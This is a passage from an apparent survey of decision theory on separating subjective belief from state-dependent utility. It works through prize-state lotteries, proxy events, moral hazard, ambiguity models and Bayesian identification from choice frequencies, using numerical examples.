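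Prize-state lotteries also help with null events. Mr Smith, who would have no use for money if his wife died, makes the same bets as a man who is certain that she will live. But the certain man prefers "$100 and she dies" to "$0 and she dies", while Mr Smith is indifferent. We can therefore tell them apart and assign her death a probability of zero for the certain man. For Mr Smith, any probability of her death below 1 fits everything he says and does. Baccelli calls this identifying beliefs "up to a conatively null event".

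The results can conflict with the usual convention even when all the classical axioms hold. The wife's ranking of acts satisfies Anscombe and Aumann's axioms, and their theorem gives a probability of 0.9 for recovery. When her hypothetical answers are added, Karni and Schmeidler's theorem gives 0.1. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* argues that in such cases Karni and Schmeidler's probability is the right representation of the agent's beliefs. Tsakas remarked in 2022 that authors who accept actual beliefs take them from the state-independent representation whenever one exists, but this paper is an exception.

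### Which comparisons fix levels

The constructions differ in how much they identify about utility. The 1983 method fixes only the units of utility. The wife compares acts under the same stipulated chances, so adding a constant to her utility in one state changes the value of every act by the same amount, without affecting her ranking of them.

Karni and Schmeidler's lotteries also fix levels, because they can differ in how likely they make recovery. Suppose the wife is indifferent between the certainty of getting $100,000 with him still paralysed and a lottery that pays no money but gives him a 0.1 chance of recovery. If we set u(0, s₂) to 0, the certain option has a utility of 100, so u(0, s₁) must be 1,000. Schervish and colleagues' auxiliary experiments can make a state more or less likely in the same way. Fishburn's conditional acts fix levels too, because the agent directly compares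 outcomes in different states.

We need only the units of her utility to find her belief. If the wife had required a 0.2 chance of recovery instead of 0.1, u(0, s₁) would be 500, but the probability she assigns to recovery would still be 0.1.

Koch and colleagues make the same division in their 2026 theory of counterfactual utility, in which both a patient's actual outcome and the outcome under the treatment not given can matter. They use "state" differently from us, to mean the proportions of patients in a whole population who would survive under each treatment. Comparing policies within a state therefore means holding those proportions fixed.

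They show that within-state comparisons leave both the proportions and the utilities unidentified. If a utility function u and proportions P represent the decision-maker's ranking of policies, so do v and Q whenever, for every type of patient,

v × Q = a × u × P + b,

where a is a positive number common to all types, and b may depend on the type but not on the treatment. This is the familiar rescaling, with types of patient in place of states.

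To compare states, the decision-maker ranks pairs of a policy and a population. Each pair specifies the proportion of each type in the population, much as a prize-state lottery specifies the probability of each state. If this ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, utility is unique up to one multiplier and one constant shared by all types, so both levels and differences of utility can be compared across types. If we then observe how the decision-maker ranks policies for a population of uncertain make-up, we can divide out the utilities to obtain the probabilities assigned to any types for whom the treatment matters.

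One of their examples shows that within-state comparisons don't capture all of a decision-maker's preferences. Suppose a decision-maker's utility is the number of available treatments under which a patient would survive. No policy can change that number, so all policies for a given population are equally good. But if everyone receives the standard treatment and dies, this decision-maker prefers a population that the experimental drug would have saved to one that no treatment would have saved.

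In Koch and colleagues' example of the two cities, a planner can afford only one programme. If the planner cares about both cities, the choice reveals only where the programme would do more good, even though it seems to be a real choice across states. People's types do not depend on which city gets the money, so any constant attached to their types cancels out. The choice therefore provides evidence about units, but comparing levels still requires imagining that one population replaces the other.

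### Are the answers only talk?

Critics object that hypothetical preferences have no clear meaning in terms of behaviour. When the wife says she prefers "$1,000 and he recovers" to "$5,000 and he stays paralysed", no actual choice would let her act on that preference. Savage's objection to verbal answers about probability seems to apply equally to what she says.

Baccelli makes the complaint more precise by sorting prize-state lotteries according to the chances they give the states. If two lotteries both give recovery a chance of 0.1, which is what the wife actually believes, choosing between them is like choosing between ordinary acts. If both give it a chance of 0.5, her preference is a *counterfactual choice*, the one she would make if she had that belief. If one gives it 0.1 and the other 0.5, she would have to hold both beliefs at once to choose between them, and Baccelli calls this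 an *impossible choice*. He compares such choices to judgments in welfare economics about whether it is better to be one person in one situation or another person in a different one. Savage's redescribed consequences created impossible options, whereas each of Karni and Schmeidler's lotteries is coherent on its own and only the choice between some of them is impossible.

Karni and Schmeidler defend counterfactual choices with the example of a football fan who will go to a match if the forecast gives less than a 10% chance of rain and otherwise watch it on television. He can state this choice before he sees the forecast and act on it afterwards. They concede that it is harder to imagine a real choice between sitting in the stadium in the rain and sitting at home while the sun shines. They still find such comparisons conceivable, and point out that people sometimes choose between different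 probabilities, as when a traveller cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land.

It seems that we can find a unique belief without impossible choices, although Baccelli holds that we can't because a ranking under a single stipulated probability isn't enough. The wife's two lotteries both gave her husband an even chance of recovery, and they were enough to show that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. Similar questions at a second stipulated probability would check whether she was taking the stipulations seriously. We need impossible choices to learn how much she values the recovery itself, but we can find her belief without knowing that.

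We can't use her real choices to correct a wrong answer about value, which is more worrying. The consistency axiom compares the two rankings only within each state, so it would hold whatever ratio she gave. The table shows what we would infer if her real bets stayed the same.

| Value of a dollar if he recovers, relative to its value if he stays paralysed, according to her hypothetical answers | Inferred probability of recovery |
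|---|---|
| 27 | 0.25 |
| 54 | 0.143 |
| 81 | 0.10 |
| 162 | 0.053 |

Answering 54 instead of 81 causes as large an error as answering 0.75 instead of 0.80 in the drug trial. The first mistake is probably easier to make, since few people have had to think about such ratios. If we are willing to trust what she says, it may be better to skip the lotteries and ask her how likely her husband is to recover.

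The indirect route has two advantages. First, it relies on her answers about value instead of her own report of her belief, which helps if we distrust that report, as when a psychologist suspects wishful thinking. Second, as Baccelli notes, part of the evidence still consists of real choices. If she tells her friends that the chance of recovery is 0.3 but bets as though it were 0.1, her choices between lotteries will reveal the belief she acts on.

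### Must preferences extend beyond choices?

Baccelli argues that if an agent can't influence the events in question, any complete solution to the problem of state-dependent utility must use preferences that go beyond choices, such as hypothetical ones. Economists usually require that every statement about preference translate into one about choice. If Baccelli is right, they can't keep that requirement and still identify beliefs.

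Baccelli begins with people like the downhearted Mr Smith, whose choices satisfy all of Savage's postulates. Even defenders of the standard view agree that more choices of the same kind would not single out one pair of belief and utility, so they have to assume state-independent utility. He observes that Karni and Schmeidler's framework turns this assumption into a preference that the agent may or may not have, which is indifference between "$50 and she lives" and "$50 and she dies", and likewise for every other sum. Reading beliefs from bets requires only equal units of utility across the two states, but this condition also requires equal levels. A husband who wants his wife to live, but would value money just as much if she died, fails the condition even though his bets reveal his belief.

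Baccelli then turns to people whose preferences visibly change with the state. He imagines someone whose utility for x dollars is x, −x, √x or −√x, depending on which of four events occurs. He knows of no extension of Savage's theorem that could construct a probability for this person from ordinary choices. Existing approaches compare bets across states, but these states may have too little in common for this to work. He concludes that we need direct access to the person's utilities, which means going beyond choices.

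The proxy method is a counterexample to this part of the argument, because it never compares the value of money across states. Consider the ascetic Mr Smith, who gives his wife a two-thirds chance of surviving but would want less money if she died. Suppose that half of all patients carry a gene that is correlated with survival, and he has no stake in whether she carries it once he knows whether she has survived. We ask him how likely she is to carry it if she lives, and how likely if she dies. For the question about her death, we reward accuracy with a better chance of receiving the *smaller* of two sums, since that is what he would want. He answers 0.6 and 0.3. If λ is his probability that she survives, then

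0.6λ + 0.3(1 − λ) = 0.5,

so λ is 2/3, as Baccelli stipulated. The same approach would work for the person with four utility functions, given a proxy with at least four possible outcomes and linearly independent answers. It fails for the devastated Mr Smith, because no payment would give him a reason to answer the question about her death carefully. But prize-state lotteries can't identify his belief either.

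All the evidence from Mr Smith consists of choices for real stakes. Baccelli could correctly reply that his point about the downhearted husband now applies to the enlarged set of states. When the wife had an extra use for money if her husband recovered on the drug, her choices satisfied all of Tsakas's axioms, but the belief inferred from them was still wrong. The proxy method still needs its assumptions about her stakes and the coin to infer beliefs from choices.

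We can write the no-stakes assumption as a hypothetical preference. Suppose her husband has recovered, and consider two lotteries, each giving an even chance that he had the drug or the placebo. One pays $1,000 if he had the drug, and the other pays $1,000 if he had the placebo. If she has no stakes in the treatment, she is indifferent between them. If she has the extra use for money, she would prefer the lottery that pays if he had the drug, and the other would have to pay $1,500 to make her indifferent. Her answer to one hypothetical question could therefore reveal an error that none of her bets on his health and treatment could. Answering also requires only a counterfactual choice, since both lotteries give the treatments the same chances.

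Baccelli is right that choices alone don't identify beliefs, but the missing information can come from what the analyst knows about drugs, genes and coins rather than from the agent's hypothetical preferences. Baccelli could still object that Savage also relied on an analyst's assumption, though the assumption behind the proxy, like the one behind a good instrumental variable, is easier to believe.

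A proxy cannot identify utility levels, however. It can show that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to the wife if her husband recovers, but not that she would give up $100,000 for a 0.1 chance of his recovery. As long as she cannot affect his chances, we can learn that only by asking her.

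## Agents who influence the state, and agents who do not maximize expected utility

If the wife could affect her husband's chances of recovery, say by taking him through his exercises every morning, then whether she did so might show what his recovery is worth to her, and perhaps also how likely she thinks it is. In decision theory, *moral hazard* means that the agent can influence which state comes about. The term comes from insurance, where a homeowner with too much fire cover may become careless, or even set fire to the house. Savage's theory normally excludes such cases, but Drèze thought they could be used to solve the problem of state-dependent utility.

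Drèze first explored the idea in his 1958 doctoral dissertation, published a preview in French in 1961, and gave the complete model in 1987. Baccelli quotes Drèze's 1961 remark that we can define an event's subjective probability precisely "only when that probability is chosen by the decision-maker". This sounds paradoxical because we usually think of a probability as something a person has an opinion about, not something she picks.

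### Choosing the probability

Suppose a woman's utility is 50 + 2q if her husband recovers and q if he stays paralysed, with q in thousands of dollars. His chance of recovery is 0.5 if she helps with his exercises and 0.2 if she doesn't, and she finds helping neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The analyst sees her bets but not whether she helps.

She helps whenever his recovery would leave her better off, counting any money she would receive in each state. With no money at stake, her utility is 50 if he recovers and 0 if he stays paralysed, so she helps. If she held a policy paying $90,000 for paralysis, her utility would be 50 if he recovered and 90 if he stayed paralysed, so she would stop helping.

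While she is helping, she would give up to $2 in the state where he stays paralysed to gain $1 in the state where he recovers, since 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.5 × 2. When she isn't helping, she would give up only 50 cents, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 × 2. The analyst can look for the points where her rate of exchange changes.

| What she receives if he recovers | Payment for paralysis at which her rate changes |
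|---|---|
| $0 | $50,000 |
| $10,000 | $70,000 |
| $20,000 | $90,000 |

At each of these points she is indifferent to whether he recovers. To keep her indifferent, every extra $10,000 she receives if he recovers must be matched by an extra $20,000 if he is paralysed, so a dollar is worth twice as much to her if he recovers. Dividing her two rates of exchange by two gives odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 4, which correspond to the probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 that we started with. The top row shows that his recovery with no payment is as good for her as his paralysis with $50,000. We can therefore infer her beliefs, her utility units and her utility levels from her bets.

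The rescaling that produced rival pairs earlier no longer works. Call the numbers by which it multiplies the two probabilities x₁ and x₂. The new probabilities must add up to 1 whether she helps or not, so

0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 1 and 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 1.

The only solution is x₁ = x₂ = 1, which changes nothing. If she always used the same probability, we would have one equation and infinitely many solutions.

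### A wife who always helps

The wife in our main example has utility 1,000 + 81q if her husband recovers and q if he stays paralysed. She wants him to recover under any bet in the range we have been considering, so she always helps as much as she can. Her bets therefore depend on only one probability, and they fit as many pairs of belief and utility as before.

*State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* (Mononen 2025) uses a similar case as a counterexample to Drèze's 1987 identification theorem. An agent's utility for a sum x between 0 and 1 is x in one state and x − 1 in the other. She can lower the probability of the better state from 1/2 to any value down to 0, but she never wants to. Only the probabilities she has a reason to choose affect her bets, but the theorem counts all those she could choose.

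Drèze's later work offers a way round this difficulty if the analyst can observe the agent's actions. His example is a sailor crossing from Bermuda to the Azores, who can take on a volunteer crew to reduce the risk of losing the mast in a storm. We can apply the same method to the wife. Suppose her husband has a 0.1 chance of recovery at home and a 0.2 chance at a rehabilitation clinic. We offer her a ticket that pays $1,000 if he recovers and some larger sum if he stays paralysed, and ask her to choose between two gambles on a fair coin:

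- heads, he goes to the clinic and she gets the ticket; tails, he stays at home and she gets no ticket;
- heads, he goes to the clinic and she gets no ticket; tails, he stays at home and she gets the ticket.

He has the same chance of going to the clinic in both gambles, so neither his prospects nor any trouble the clinic causes her affects her choice. Her choice depends only on whether she would rather hold the ticket when he is at the clinic or at home. If the ticket pays $50,000 for paralysis, its value to her is 81 if he recovers and 50 if he doesn't, so she would rather hold it when he is at the clinic, where recovery is more likely. If it pays $100,000, she would rather hold it when he is at home. She is indifferent at $81,000, so we can infer that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

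We can now work out her beliefs from ordinary bets. With her husband at home, she would give up $9 in the state where he stays paralysed for $1 in the state where he recovers, so her odds of recovery are 9/81, or 1 to 9. With him at the clinic, she would give up $20.25, so her odds are 20.25/81, or 1 to 4. All her choices were among things someone could really offer her, and none required her to compare a healthy husband with a paralysed one.

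The method assumes that, given whether he has recovered, a dollar is worth the same to her wherever he was treated. Drèze acknowledges that his result identifies probabilities only among representations with this property. The assumption closely resembles the no-stakes condition on a proxy, and it can fail for similar reasons. If patients who leave the clinic still paralysed need expensive equipment, for example, the inferred ratio will be wrong.

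### When influence reveals levels

We can also learn about levels of utility from her choice between the clinic and home. Without bets, the clinic has an expected utility of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, and home has one of 100. If he stays at home, an extra $1,000 in both states is worth 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 = 9 to her, so she would give up the clinic for about $11,100. If the clinic is no trouble to her, we can infer that an extra 0.1 chance of recovery is worth 100 units of utility, and that recovery is worth 1,000.

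But suppose that visiting him there is a burden that lowers her utility by 20. She would then give up the clinic for about $8,900, and an analyst who ignored the burden would conclude that his recovery was worth only 800. The coin gambles would still give a ratio of 81, because the burden cancels out of them. So we can learn the units of utility from observable influence even when it carries a burden of unknown size, but we can learn levels only when there is no burden or we know its size.

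An unknown cost is more damaging if the analyst can't see what the agent does. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, imagines a manager who can give her employee's promotion any probability from 0 to 1, at an effort cost of 20 times that probability. She can't influence the promotion of someone in another department, which has a probability of 1/2. Her utility equals the amount of money she receives.

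If a bet pays $100 for a promotion and nothing otherwise, she would rather bet on her own employee, since 100 − 20 = 80 is more than 50. If it pays $50 for a promotion and $40 otherwise, securing the promotion would gain her only $10 at a cost of 20, so she would not do it. She would then rather bet on the stranger, since that bet is worth 45 and a bet on her own employee is worth 40. Since the prizes affect which event she bets on, she violates P4. The cautious Mr Smith also violated P4, although he had no influence over anything, because his attitude to risk depended on whether his wife lived. We therefore can't tell from the violation alone whether a person influences the state or has an attitude to risk that depends on it.

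### How many probabilities are enough

With two states, two different probabilities are enough for identification if the agent has reason to use both, but identification is harder with more states. Drèze and Rustichini (2000), in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, prove that choices under moral hazard correspond to a closed, convex set of probabilities, from which the agent picks the best one for each act. They state that choices identify this set uniquely when it is full-dimensional, which for three states means it fills an area instead of lying along a line. Otherwise choices identify the set only in part, and they suggest using hypothetical preferences to learn the rest. Our knowledge of utility is limited to the same extent.

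In a later version of the survey, they equated full dimension with the agent's belief that she can influence the probability of every state. Baccelli objects that this isn't enough. Suppose the husband might recover fully, recover partly or stay paralyzed, and his wife can choose how aggressively doctors treat him. Full recovery and paralysis are always equally likely, and more aggressive treatment makes both more likely. She influences all three states, but we can halve every probability of full recovery, multiply every probability of paralysis by 3/2, and adjust the utilities to match, without changing her bets.

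Baccelli gives a general condition in his Proposition 1, which concerns an agent who evaluates acts with a single utility function and a finite collection of probabilities, each of which gives every state a positive chance. The probability she applies may vary with the act. By this proposition, if the collection contains as many linearly independent probabilities as there are states, no other representation can assign her a utility that varies with the state but not with the act.

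The reasoning is the same as in the exercise example. Each probability distribution in the collection must still add up to 1 after we apply the multipliers to the states, so each gives one equation. Three independent equations in three unknowns have only one solution, and it must be the one where every multiplier is 1, since that always works. Baccelli illustrates the condition with two collections.

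| | Collection where identification fails | Collection where it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for one group of acts | (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) | (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) |
| For another group | (1/8, 1/2, 3/8) | (5/8, 1/8, 1/4) |
| For the remaining acts | (1/12, 2/3, 1/4) | (3/10, 1/10, 3/5) |

In the failing collection, the third state is always three times as likely as the first, and the middle row is the average of the other two. If we double the probabilities of the first state and multiply those of the third by 2/3, the rows become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), and each still adds up to 1. The agent's choices stay the same if we also halve her utility in the first state and multiply it by 3/2 in the third. We therefore cannot tell from her choices whether she thinks the third state is three times as likely as the first or equally likely.

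Her choices still reveal the probabilities of the second state, which are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 under every permissible set of multipliers, but not how the remaining probability divides between the other two states. In the successful collection, no such pattern links the states, and the only permissible multiplier for each state is 1.

Mononen shows that the proposition is false as stated. Suppose an ordinary expected-utility agent gives each of two states a probability of 1/2, and we assign a different probability, such as (0.9, 0.1), only to the act that pays nothing in either state. Every probability gives that act the same expected utility, so her choices don't change. The collection now contains two linearly independent probabilities, but the added one has no effect on her choices, and her beliefs are as hard to identify as before. (Mononen's version uses (1, 0), which Baccelli's assumptions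 exclude, but the objection doesn't depend on those numbers.) The proposition needs the further condition that her choices could not be the same without the probabilities we are counting. Baccelli's successful example meets this condition if, for instance, the agent can bring about any of the three probabilities without any loss of utility and picks the best one for each act.

### Caution instead of influence

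The probability applied to an act can also vary from one act to another when the agent has no influence over the state. Someone with little evidence may be unable to settle on one probability and may judge each act by how badly it could turn out. Decision theorists call uncertainty without definite probabilities *ambiguity*. In *maxmin expected utility*, a model that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, the agent has a set of probabilities, or priors. She calculates an act's expected utility under each one and values the act at the lowest result.

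Suppose a woman's priors for her husband's recovery and paralysis range from (0.3, 0.7) to (0.6, 0.4), and she values a ticket by its expected utility under the worst of these priors. A ticket that gives her 100 units of utility if he recovers, and none if he doesn't, is worth 30 to her, because the lowest probability of recovery is 0.3. A ticket that gives her 100 units only if he stays paralysed is worth 40, because the lowest probability of paralysis is 0.4. No single prior could yield both values, since 0.3 and 0.4 don't add up to 1.

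Rescaling fails here for the reason it failed under moral hazard. The multipliers must satisfy

0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂ = 1 and 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ = 1,

and again both must be 1. If her only prior were (0.3, 0.7), we could double the probability of recovery and multiply that of paralysis by 4/7. Applied to the other end of her range, however, those multipliers would give probabilities that add up to about 1.43.

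Her insurance purchases reveal her utilities. Suppose her utility is 2q if he recovers and q if he doesn't, where q is the amount of money she has, and she starts with $60,000 in either case. Her utility is higher if he recovers, so she uses the lower probability of recovery, 0.3. An insurer offers to pay her $1 if he stays paralysed for every $1 she gives up if he recovers. Each dollar she moves this way lowers her expected utility by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and raises it by 0.7, so she buys. When she has moved $20,000, she has $40,000 if he recovers and $80,000 if he doesn't, and her utility is the same in both states. If she moved more, her utility would be lower if he recovers, so she would use the higher probability of recovery, 0.6. Another dollar would then lower her expected utility by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and raise it by only 0.4, so she stops.

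If the insurer offered $2 for every $1, she would stop at $45,000 if he recovers and $90,000 if he stays paralysed. Both stopping points give her twice as much money if he stays paralysed, so we can infer that a dollar is worth twice as much to her if he recovers. At almost any price, an expected-utility maximizer with utility proportional to money would instead buy as much cover as she could get or none at all. In Mononen's own, simpler example, a buyer whose priors range from 0 to 1 considers only the worse of the two states, so she buys exactly enough insurance to make them equally good.

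Caution doesn't help with the wife in our main example, though. She is always better off if her husband recovers, so a cautious version of her would evaluate every bet using the lowest probability of recovery. She would be indistinguishable from an ordinary expected-utility agent with that belief. As with influence, we need bets large enough that she would be better off if he didn't recover.

*A Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility* (Hill, 2019) also separates imprecise beliefs from state-dependent tastes, using a model of agents who dislike uncertainty. According to Mononen, Hill assumes that the best and worst acts each give the agent the same utility in every state. This provides two fixed points on a common utility scale. The wife has no such points, since the most money she could receive leaves her far better off if her husband is healthy.

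### Full-dimensional uncertainty

Mononen proves his main theorem for dual-self expected utility, a broad family of models. Each model can be pictured as a game in which an optimistic self chooses a set of probabilities, and then a pessimistic self chooses the worst probability in that set. Maxmin expected utility is the special case in which the optimist has only one set to choose from. He shows that choices identify the agent's beliefs and state-dependent utilities if and only if she has *full-dimensional uncertainty*. Her beliefs are the smallest convex set containing every probability that her choices require. Her utilities are unique up to a change of unit and zero that all states share, so both units and levels can be compared across states.

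With two states, full-dimensional uncertainty requires only that this set contain more than one probability. With three, the set must cover an area, so Baccelli's failing collection doesn't qualify. Mononen also states the condition in terms of choices. If an agent is indifferent between two acts, and remains indifferent whenever both are mixed with any third act at the same odds, then she must be indifferent between what they yield in each state. If one act were better in some states and worse in others, uncertainty about the relative odds of those states would make her prefer one mixture to the other for some third act.

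Some models let the agent take improbable priors less seriously by adding a different penalty to the expected utility under each prior. In this wider family, full-dimensional uncertainty identifies beliefs and utility units but not utility levels, because the analyst can add a constant to utility in one state and offset it in the penalties without affecting any choice.

We can learn less from the theorem when some odds are known. Suppose the wife's priors disagree about everything in the drug trial except that the coin was fair. We can multiply the probabilities of both drug cells by 1.2 and those of both placebo cells by 0.8. The total is still 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1 under every prior, so we can divide the utilities in those cells by the same factors and predict the same choices. We therefore can't tell from her choices whether a dollar is worth more to her when her husband has had the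 drug, which we would need to know to check that the trial is a proxy. The fair coin that makes the proxy calculation possible also prevents us from using the theorem to test the calculation's main assumption.

Mononen describes the failure of identification under expected utility as a knife-edge case, because even a slight departure from expected utility can restore identification. This is mathematically correct, but a slight departure would be very hard to use. Suppose a dollar is worth 81 times as much to a woman if her husband recovers, her priors for his recovery run from 0.099 to 0.101, and she cares little enough about the recovery itself that a bet can reverse which state she prefers. To gain a dollar if he recovers, she would give up $8.90 if he does not on one side of the point where her preference reverses, and $9.10 on the other. To find the 81, an analyst would have to locate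 that small change at several levels of wealth, and ordinary inconsistency in her answers would hide it.

### Weights that depend on rank

In *rank-dependent* models, the weight an agent gives to a state depends on whether the act's outcome in that state is one of its better or worse ones. For example, the cautious woman with priors from 0.3 to 0.6 gives recovery a weight of 0.3 when it is the better state for her and 0.6 when it is the worse one.

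Economists have disagreed about whether such weights solve the problem. As Mononen summarizes the exchange, *On the robustness of indeterminacy in subjective probability* (Chew and Wang 2020) gave an example with two states in which choices identify a rank-dependent agent's utilities and probabilities. Later that year, *On the indeterminacy of the representation of beliefs by probabilities* (Karni 2020) showed that identification fails when the probabilities themselves depend on rank. Whether the weights solve the problem therefore depends partly on where rank enters the model.

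Suppose the cautious woman has a single belief about recovery and a habit of turning probabilities into weights. We know only that this habit gives larger weights to larger probabilities. It turns her belief in recovery into 0.3 when recovery is the better state, and her belief in paralysis into 0.4 when paralysis is the better state. Any belief in recovery between 0 and 0.5 is compatible with these weights, so even if we know them and her utilities, we can't tell whether she thinks her husband's chance of recovery is one in ten or four in ten. More bets on events with other probabilities would tell us more about her habit, but we would still be assuming that she has one belief and one habit.

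### What the set of probabilities represents

The same doubt applies to a set of priors. It is tempting to read the range from 0.3 to 0.6 as the woman's opinion, and to regard the maxmin rule as merely her way of acting on it. But suppose her opinion ranges from 0.15 to 0.75, and she gives a weight of 3/4 to the worst case and 1/4 to the best. When recovery is the better state, the probability she applies to it is

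0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.3,

and when it is the worse state, she applies

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.6.

She makes the same choices as the woman with the narrower range and the more pessimistic rule, although her beliefs are less definite and the other woman dislikes uncertainty more. Baccelli makes the general point that sets of priors derived from choices seem to combine beliefs with attitudes such as uncertainty aversion.

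Choice identifies the utilities better than the beliefs here. Both women stop buying insurance when they have twice as much money in the state where he stays paralysed, so under either description a dollar is worth twice as much if he recovers. That would not help Mrs Smith much, because she needs the belief.

Moral hazard raises a similar difficulty. The woman who could help with the exercises evaluated each bet using whichever probability, 0.5 or 0.2, was better for her. Someone with no influence would place the same bets if she thought the probability lay between those figures and always assumed the value most favourable to her. Baccelli shows that, in Savage's framework, costless and unobserved influence is behaviourally indistinguishable from such optimism. We therefore can't tell from the woman's bets alone whether she believes she can help her husband or is just optimistic.

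Even if we know that she has influence, the probabilities we find are about her own powers as well as his illness. Baccelli argues that this replaces one identification problem with another. An observer who wants to use her opinion usually needs a probability that doesn't depend on what she does, and a range from 0.2 to 0.5 is not such a probability. If Mr Smith were going to operate on his wife himself, his bets might reveal that he could give her anything from a 0.4 to a 0.7 chance of surviving, depending on how much care he took. His wife would still not know what he thought of her chances with another surgeon. The objection is weaker when we can observe the agent's actions. The probabilities we found for home and for the clinic are each for a definite course of treatment, and may be what a doctor or an insurer wants.

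### Utility that depends on the act

All these results assume that utility doesn't vary with the act. Without that premise, an analyst could choose new multipliers for each act, and the same problem would arise for each one separately. Baccelli notes that the premise is weaker than Savage's assumption of state-independent utility, and that it is hard to say what it would mean for the state-dependence of someone's utility to change from act to act. But he considers the two assumptions comparable in kind, because choices can't establish either one.

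The premise is least secure when influencing the state takes effort, since the effort will depend on what the agent stands to gain. Baccelli gives an example with three states, where act f pays 49, 25 or 1 and act g pays 2, 2 or 32. An ordinary agent who assigns the states probabilities (1/5, 3/5, 1/5), and whose utility equals the payment, values f at 25 and g at 8.

Another agent works to improve her odds. When she takes f, her probabilities are (12/35, 17/35, 6/35) and her utility is the square root of the payment. The expected utility of f is then

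7 × 12/35 + 5 × 17/35 + 1 × 6/35 = 5,

so f is as good for her as a certain payment of 25. When she takes g, her probabilities are (0, 1/2, 1/2) and her utility is the base-2 logarithm of the payment. The expected utility of g is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 5 = 3, so g is as good for her as a certain payment of 8. In both cases she has moved probability towards the larger payments, and the change in her utility, which we can interpret as the cost of her efforts, exactly offsets the benefit.

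Baccelli proves that such offsetting is always possible. An agent who constantly influences events may therefore look to an analyst like an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, leaving the analyst no extra probabilities to work with.

### The ordinary agent

The wife as we first met her has no influence over her husband's recovery and maximizes expected utility with a single belief. Whatever bets she already holds, she would give up $9 in the state where he stays paralysed for $1 in the state where he recovers. Her rate of exchange never changes, so there is no switching point to find. Her one belief gives one equation for the multipliers,

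0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ = 1,

and x₁ = 9 with x₂ = 1/9 is among its solutions. Those multipliers give back the state-independent pair, with its belief of 0.9. More states would not help, because each would add an unknown without adding an equation.

Baccelli finds this result unpleasant because many theorists regard expected utility as the standard of rational choice. An agent who departs from that standard in the right way may reveal her beliefs, at least under the assumptions above, but one who meets it does not. The choices of an agent who maximizes expected utility could reveal more only if she made some of them with a different probability in mind. Since she can't change her husband's chances, she would have to learn something about them.

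## Beliefs revealed by choices made after receiving information

As we saw when the wife learned a test result, news about the state changes an agent's bets in the same way under rival pairs of belief and utility, so a single change doesn't separate belief from utility. *Bayesian Identification* (Lu 2019) adds evidence on how often an agent makes each choice when she faces the same sort of decision many times, with new information each time.

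### A loan officer's approval rate

Suppose a loan officer interviews every applicant. An interview goes well with probability 0.8 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0.3 if not. These two numbers are the *signal structure*. The analyst knows them but can't see how any interview went. On the bank's standard terms, the officer approves a loan after a good interview and refuses it after a bad one, and she approves 70% of applicants. If p is her *prior*, the probability of repayment she has in mind before an interview, then

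0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.7,

so p is 0.8. Her gain from a repaid loan does not appear in the equation.

We can find the officer's utility by varying the loan's terms. Suppose the bank earns x dollars on a repaid loan for every dollar it would lose on a default. To the officer, a dollar earned on a repaid loan counts k times as much as a dollar lost on a default. She approves when her odds of repayment, multiplied by k and x, are at least 1. Her odds are 4 to 1 before the interview, 32 to 3 after a good one and 8 to 7 after a bad one.

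If k is 1/2, perhaps because defaults damage her career, she approves after a good interview once x reaches about $0.19, and after a bad one once x reaches $1.75. As x rises, her approval rate therefore jumps from 0 to 70% and then to 100%. An observer can infer her prior from the height of the first jump, and k from the values of x at which the jumps occur. If k were 1, the jumps would be the same height but occur at half those values of x.

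In the easier of Lu's two cases, the analyst knows the signal structure, and choice frequencies under a single source of information are enough to identify beliefs and state-dependent utilities. Lu assumes that the agent updates by Bayes's rule and that signals change her beliefs but not her tastes.

### Two sources of information

If the analyst doesn't know the 0.8 and the 0.3, the approval rates are consistent with many priors. Given a value of k, the analyst can use the two cutoffs to calculate how likely the officer thinks repayment is after each kind of interview. Her prior must be the average of those probabilities, weighted by how often each kind occurs. If k is 1, the probabilities are 0.84 and 0.36 and the prior is 0.70. If k is 1/2, they are 0.91 and 0.53 and the prior is 0.80.

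Lu proves that a second source of information is enough to determine k if one source is strictly more informative than the other. Suppose the bank introduces an automated credit score. The interview and score together are favourable with probability 0.9 if the applicant would repay and 0.1 if not. The officer's approval rate on the standard terms rises to 74%, and her cutoffs move to about $0.06 and $4.50. The score can't change what she believed about applicants before she knew anything about them, so the correct k must give the same prior with the score as without it.

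| Assumed k | Prior implied by her choices without any information | With interviews | With interviews and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1/4 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Only the true value of k, 1/2, gives the same prior each time. Better information spreads the officer's probabilities further apart without changing their average. If we assume the wrong k, we multiply all her odds by the same wrong number, which stretches the scale of probability more in some places than in others. The average on this distorted scale depends on how spread out the probabilities are, so it changes when the information improves.

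The column for no information, the least informative source, corresponds to an earlier form of the theory. According to *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2016), an analyst who observes preferences before the signal and choice frequencies after it can identify the prior, the signal structure and the utilities.

By the statistician David Blackwell's standard test, one source is more informative than another if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. Lu's theorem uses a weaker ranking. Lu's earlier *Random Choice and Private Information* showed that better-informed agents make more dispersed choices, so an analyst can compare how informed people are without seeing their signals.

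### Whether the officer expects what happens

If 80% of the applicants would repay, 70% of interviews will go well, whatever the officer believes. The equation therefore gives the true repayment rate, which is her prior only if she expects good interviews as often as they actually occur. Lu (2016) stated a similar requirement as a separate condition, under which beliefs are *calibrated* to the observed frequency of the states.

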